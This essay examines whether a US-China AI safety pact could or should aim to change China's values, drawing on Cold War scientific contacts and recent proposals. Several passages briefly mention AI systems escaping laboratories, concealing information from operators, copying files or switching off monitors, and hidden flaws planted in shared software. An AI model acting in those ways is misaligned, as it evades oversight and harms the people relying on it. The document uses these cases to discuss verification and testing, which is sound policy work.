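In *Unarmed forces*, Matthew Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews to trace contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, physicians and activists from Nikita Khrushchev's time to Boris Yeltsin's. He focused on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. Many of the scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 to discuss nuclear danger. He argues that Soviet scientists took ideas from these meetings to their leaders and sometimes changed policy.

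One of these contacts resembled the laboratory visits in an AI pact. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. The agreement let American scientists help show that outsiders could monitor a test ban, which the Reagan administration doubted.

Evangelista found that Soviet centralisation both helped and hindered the scientists. Scientists with access to the leader could change policy quickly, but few had it. When Gorbachev opened up the political system, more scientists could speak, but so could the generals who disagreed with them.

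The physicist Andrei Sakharov moved from worrying about weapons to demanding political freedom. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and later campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and warned about missile defences. In 1968 he wrote an essay, soon published abroad, that called for freedom of thought and for socialism and capitalism to converge. A foreign minister who hopes a pact will change her partner's values would want its engineers to change as he did. But Sakharov worked at a secret weapons centre and had hardly any contact with foreign scientists, so meetings like Pugwash can't explain much of this change. The Soviet government barred him from secret work, and in 1980 it banished him to the city of Gorky.

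Evangelista's argument remains open to dispute. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) contrasts the argument with the conservative belief that Reagan's hard line was vital to the Soviet collapse. Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to interview notes that Russian Peace and Democracy published as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

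### Human rights in the Helsinki Final Act

The strongest case for the hope comes from a broad agreement, the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return, Western European governments insisted on a commitment to human rights and promises about family reunification, travel and access to information. The act was not legally binding.

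In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that these promises helped bring down communist rule. He drew on documents and interviews to trace how people used the promises. Communist newspapers had published the text, so citizens could quote it back at their governments. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited Helsinki in their manifesto, Charter 77. Reports of violations reached Western politicians, who raised them with communist governments at follow-up conferences.

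On Thomas's account, Soviet officials faced pressure from people at home and abroad to keep a public promise their governments had made on human rights. The officials did not have to come to like human rights by spending time with Western diplomats. A narrow AI pact would contain no such promise. It might require 72-hour incident reports, but an engineer fired by her laboratory for signing a petition could not use that clause to defend herself.

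The promise did not protect the people who relied on it, at least at first. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. His group disbanded in 1982. Thomas can show that dissidents used the Final Act, but it is much harder to show that communist rule would have lasted longer without it.

Helsinki also shows that open pressure for political change need not destroy security cooperation. The Soviet Union stayed in the Helsinki process despite years of criticism. Strategic arms talks did break down in Moscow in March 1977, a month after President Jimmy Carter annoyed Leonid Brezhnev by writing to Sakharov, but mainly because Carter wanted much deeper cuts than the two sides had previously discussed. They signed a treaty two years later. Moscow had agreed to the human-rights terms and could see how the West was using them, which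 would not be true of a concealed convergence plan.

### East and West German researchers

In 1984 Egon Bahr, who had proposed "change through rapprochement" two decades earlier, took over a peace research institute in Hamburg. Its staff held regular talks with an East Berlin institute that advised East Germany's leaders. They discussed common security, the idea that in a nuclear age neither side can make itself safe by making the other less safe.

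One East German participant later recalled that his government had practical reasons for allowing such contacts. It could sound out West German politicians and prepare deals without formal diplomacy, and informers reported on the people involved. But he thought the talks had weakened the regime, because they left its experts without a convincing alternative to common security. At the two institutes' last meeting, in spring 1990, the East Germans represented rival parties and argued more with each other than with their hosts.

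He later worked at Bahr's institute, so he had some reason to think well of the talks. His account suggests that they changed ideas about security first, and that political disagreement became public when the regime was already collapsing. It also suggests that contact may affect a government's advisers without affecting its leaders. East Germany's ruling party resisted Gorbachev's reforms almost to the end.

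The historian Timothy Garton Ash is more sceptical. In a collection of essays, *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (Garton Ash, Bender and colleagues, 1994), he argues that West Germany hoped to make East Germany more liberal by making it more stable, but for fifteen years achieved only stability. By 1986, East Germany was further behind Poland and Hungary in political and economic reform than it had been in 1966. Its leader, Erich Honecker, used Western money as a substitute for reform. An AI pact could similarly give an authoritarian government prestige and protection that make reform seem less necessary.

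### Why the causes are hard to separate

Willy Brandt told Garton Ash that the West European left's new thinking about security had been decisive in changing Soviet foreign policy. Helmut Kohl told him that NATO's missile deployment had been decisive. Garton Ash asked each man whether anyone in Moscow had confirmed his explanation, and both named Gorbachev.

People who took part in a negotiation tend to remember their own part as important, and a leader may agree with each of them out of courtesy. Communist governments, by contrast, did not want to admit in their own records that the West had influenced them. Western countries also followed several policies towards the same state at once, so historians have trouble separating the effect of talks about missiles from the effects of trade, military pressure and economic failure. Garton Ash thinks the main causes of the Soviet collapse lay inside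 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

Selection is also a problem. A government that agrees to host foreign evaluators may already be opening up, and it will probably send its most adaptable people to meet them. If those people later favour reform, they may have favoured it before the meetings. Ideally, researchers would compare two similar regimes, only one of which had signed a pact, but there are too few regimes and they differ in too many ways.

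With AI, the extra contact might also be tiny. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans on AI safety papers. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. If all this has not made China's government more liberal, two visits a year by a few evaluators probably won't either. The evaluators would meet people closer to the government, which might matter more than how many people they meet, but the government would also watch those people more closely.

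### What researchers recommend for AI

Recent proposals for cooperation between the United States and China do not depend on political change. Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals may cooperate out of self-interest, to control risks that cross borders, avoid unintended escalation or share costs. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

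They then consider the risks of rivals working together on AI safety. Joint research might make AI more dangerous, help one side catch up, reveal secrets or let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They conclude that joint work may be particularly suitable for shared protocols and for methods of verifying what the other side is doing with its AI. Jointly testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is riskier, because the tests involve sensitive information.

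Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, about two-thirds of them Chinese. They read each document in its original language, labelled every passage that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI, and graded how much the two countries' positions overlapped. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy, where it was weak, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how an AI system works.

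These results have limits. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. They settled disagreements over grades by discussion and did not calculate how often readers agreed. But they left out international declarations, so diplomatic politeness alone does not explain the overlap. Beliefs about risk can evidently converge even when political values remain far apart, since two countries with opposed political systems were describing many of the same dangers before any pact existed.

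In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models. They would start with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They do not want a treaty or even shared norms. They also warn against using the talks to make China restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see this as a "backdoor way" of holding back its AI industry. The same warning applies to a plan to make China's values converge with those of democracies, because that hidden purpose would be even more threatening to Beijing.

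In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help each learn better methods and see whether the other understood the danger. He thinks trust is unrealistic and unnecessary. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

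Sheehan also wants Americans to learn from China's system for registering and testing models, while rejecting its restrictions on speech. Americans can copy a Chinese testing procedure without adopting the politics behind it, and Chinese officials can do the same with American procedures. This helps the pact, but it weakens the hope of changing an authoritarian partner's values, because years of successful technical exchange might leave both sides' politics unchanged.

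### Chinese experts and American motives

Chinese experts broadly welcomed the dialogue announced in May 2026, and several asked for something like a narrow pact. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) collects their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to report AI incidents. She feared that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command.

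Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attached conditions, saying that China would not accept being drawn into "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US" and that safety should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, scientific exchange or the movement of talent.

Three research assistants at Cai's centre are more explicit about American motives. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they cite Bessent's statement that Washington would put American methods and "U.S. values" into AI models, then spread them around the world, and they read it as an attempt to build American values into global AI rules. They still think the prospects for cooperation are promising.

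These experts worry about American dominance of AI rules, and none of them accuses Washington of using the dialogue to change China's political system. But scholars at Chinese universities have little freedom to discuss threats to the Party's rule, so we should not infer much from their silence, and Chinese officials may still suspect Washington of this.

Americans have given China other grounds for suspicion. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, one of the former officials who value the talks as a source of intelligence, spoke of learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official who read this could reasonably want to limit laboratory visits, even if he never worried about democracy. If he then learned that the Americans had chosen their evaluators for political reasons, he would have a second reason to keep them out.

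### Clauses about what a model may say

Only some safety clauses affect the Party's control of information. A requirement to report within 72 hours that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory has no bearing on who should govern China. A clause on what models may tell their users is much more sensitive.

China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The official list of these values includes democracy and freedom, but the Party decides what those words mean. Sheehan says China intended its early AI rules to stop the technology from disrupting existing controls on information.

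A 2024 Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, explains how to test for this. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the same standard as evidence that China, like the United States, wants AI systems to be more transparent to users. A negotiator could therefore propose adopting parts of the standard as common ground, then find that "safety" in its next section means political censorship.

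Suppose the two countries agree to test whether models conceal information. Safety researchers want such tests because a model that conceals information from its operators could be dangerous. An evaluator asks a Chinese model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and gets a refusal. The evaluator might record a failure of honesty, while the Chinese developer would say the refusal complied with the law. If the democracy insisted on publishing the result, Beijing would probably see the test as an attack on its censorship.

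Beijing would have some basis for this. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported security flaws, and also that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Americans have good reason to want to know this before they use a Chinese model. But if the same officials later propose a joint test for honesty, Chinese negotiators will want to know which questions it includes.

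The two sides could avoid most of this if they tested for concealment by asking the model about its own actions, such as whether it copied a file or switched off a monitor. A democracy that cared only about safety would lose very little by agreeing to that.

### When hope replaces protection

Hope can also endanger a pact by making a democracy accept weak terms. In *To Tango Alone*, Christopher Ford (2020), then an American assistant secretary of state, argues that this happened with the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. He objected that the agreement would let Iran expand its uranium enrichment in later years, and thought its supporters could accept this only because they expected the agreement to have changed Iran by then. He argues similarly that Western governments helped China rise because they believed a warm enough welcome would tame its authoritarianism.

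Ford served an administration that had abandoned the Iran agreement, and he infers the hope largely from the agreement's terms and from speeches about better relations. A simpler explanation for the time limits is that Iran would not have accepted permanent restrictions. Barack Obama told The New York Times in July 2015 that he measured the agreement only by whether it kept Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, not by whether it changed Iran's regime.

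Even if Ford is wrong about Obama, the danger he describes is real. Suppose the partner offers to admit evaluators for only five years. A minister who expects the regime to be friendlier by then may accept too easily. She should ask what would protect her country in the sixth year if the regime were still as secretive.

### What a convergence plan might cost

Invented numbers can illustrate the risk of acting on the hope. Suppose a pact is worth 100 to a democracy and has a 0.8 chance of holding, but only a 0.6 chance if the partner comes to suspect a plan to change its values. That suspicion would lower the pact's expected value from 80 to 60.

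To make up for this, the plan has to make convergence more likely by:

(value of the pact × fall in its chance of holding) ÷ value of convergence

If convergence is worth 50, the plan must make it 40 percentage points more likely (20 ÷ 50). If it is worth 1,000, 2 points are enough. The table varies the other invented numbers one at a time.

| Change to the example | Rise needed if convergence is worth 50 | Rise needed if convergence is worth 1,000 |
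|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 points | 2 points |
| The plan has only a 50% chance of arousing suspicion | 20 points | 1 point |
| Suspicion cuts the pact's chance of holding to 0.4 | 80 points | 4 points |
| The pact is worth 1,000 | Impossible | 20 points |
| The pact is worth 10,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

The answer depends mostly on how much the democracy values convergence compared with the pact. Someone who thinks a liberal China would make the next century far better might choose 1,000. But a pact that might prevent millions of deaths could easily be worth more than that, and in the last row even certain convergence would not make up for the loss. The two values are also connected, because a catastrophe would harm the people the democracy hopes will become free.

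The calculation is generous to the plan because it treats convergence as separate from the pact's survival. Suppose convergence can happen only while the pact holds, and that ordinary contact under a lasting pact has a 10 per cent chance of producing it. Without the plan, the pact has an 80 per cent chance of holding, so the overall chance of convergence is 8 per cent. If convergence is worth 1,000, the plan must raise that overall chance to 10 per cent to break even. But the plan also cuts the pact's chance of holding to 60 per cent, so the chance of convergence under a lasting pact has to rise from 10 to about 17 per cent. If convergence is worth 50, it has to rise to 80 per cent.

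A plan to change the other state's values could also make convergence less likely. A government that discovers such a plan may arrest the engineers who attended the seminars and stop sending others abroad. The democracy would then have damaged both the pact and the prospects for reform.

A minister could not learn from the work of Johnston, Evangelista or Thomas whether a particular plan would raise the chance of convergence by 2 percentage points, lower it by 2 or leave it unchanged. If she values convergence highly enough, she can justify almost any plan with a guess that nobody can check. She can more easily see some of the damage a plan does to the pact, such as when the partner cancels a visit or sends its reports late.

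A democracy may be suspected of planning to change its partner's values even if it has no such plan. In the repeated game, a partner that expects the pact to collapse gives less weight to its future benefits and so has more reason to cheat. The democracy can easily reduce this risk by letting the partner choose which engineers attend, provided they can answer the evaluators' questions, and by publishing the technical qualifications it requires of its own evaluators.
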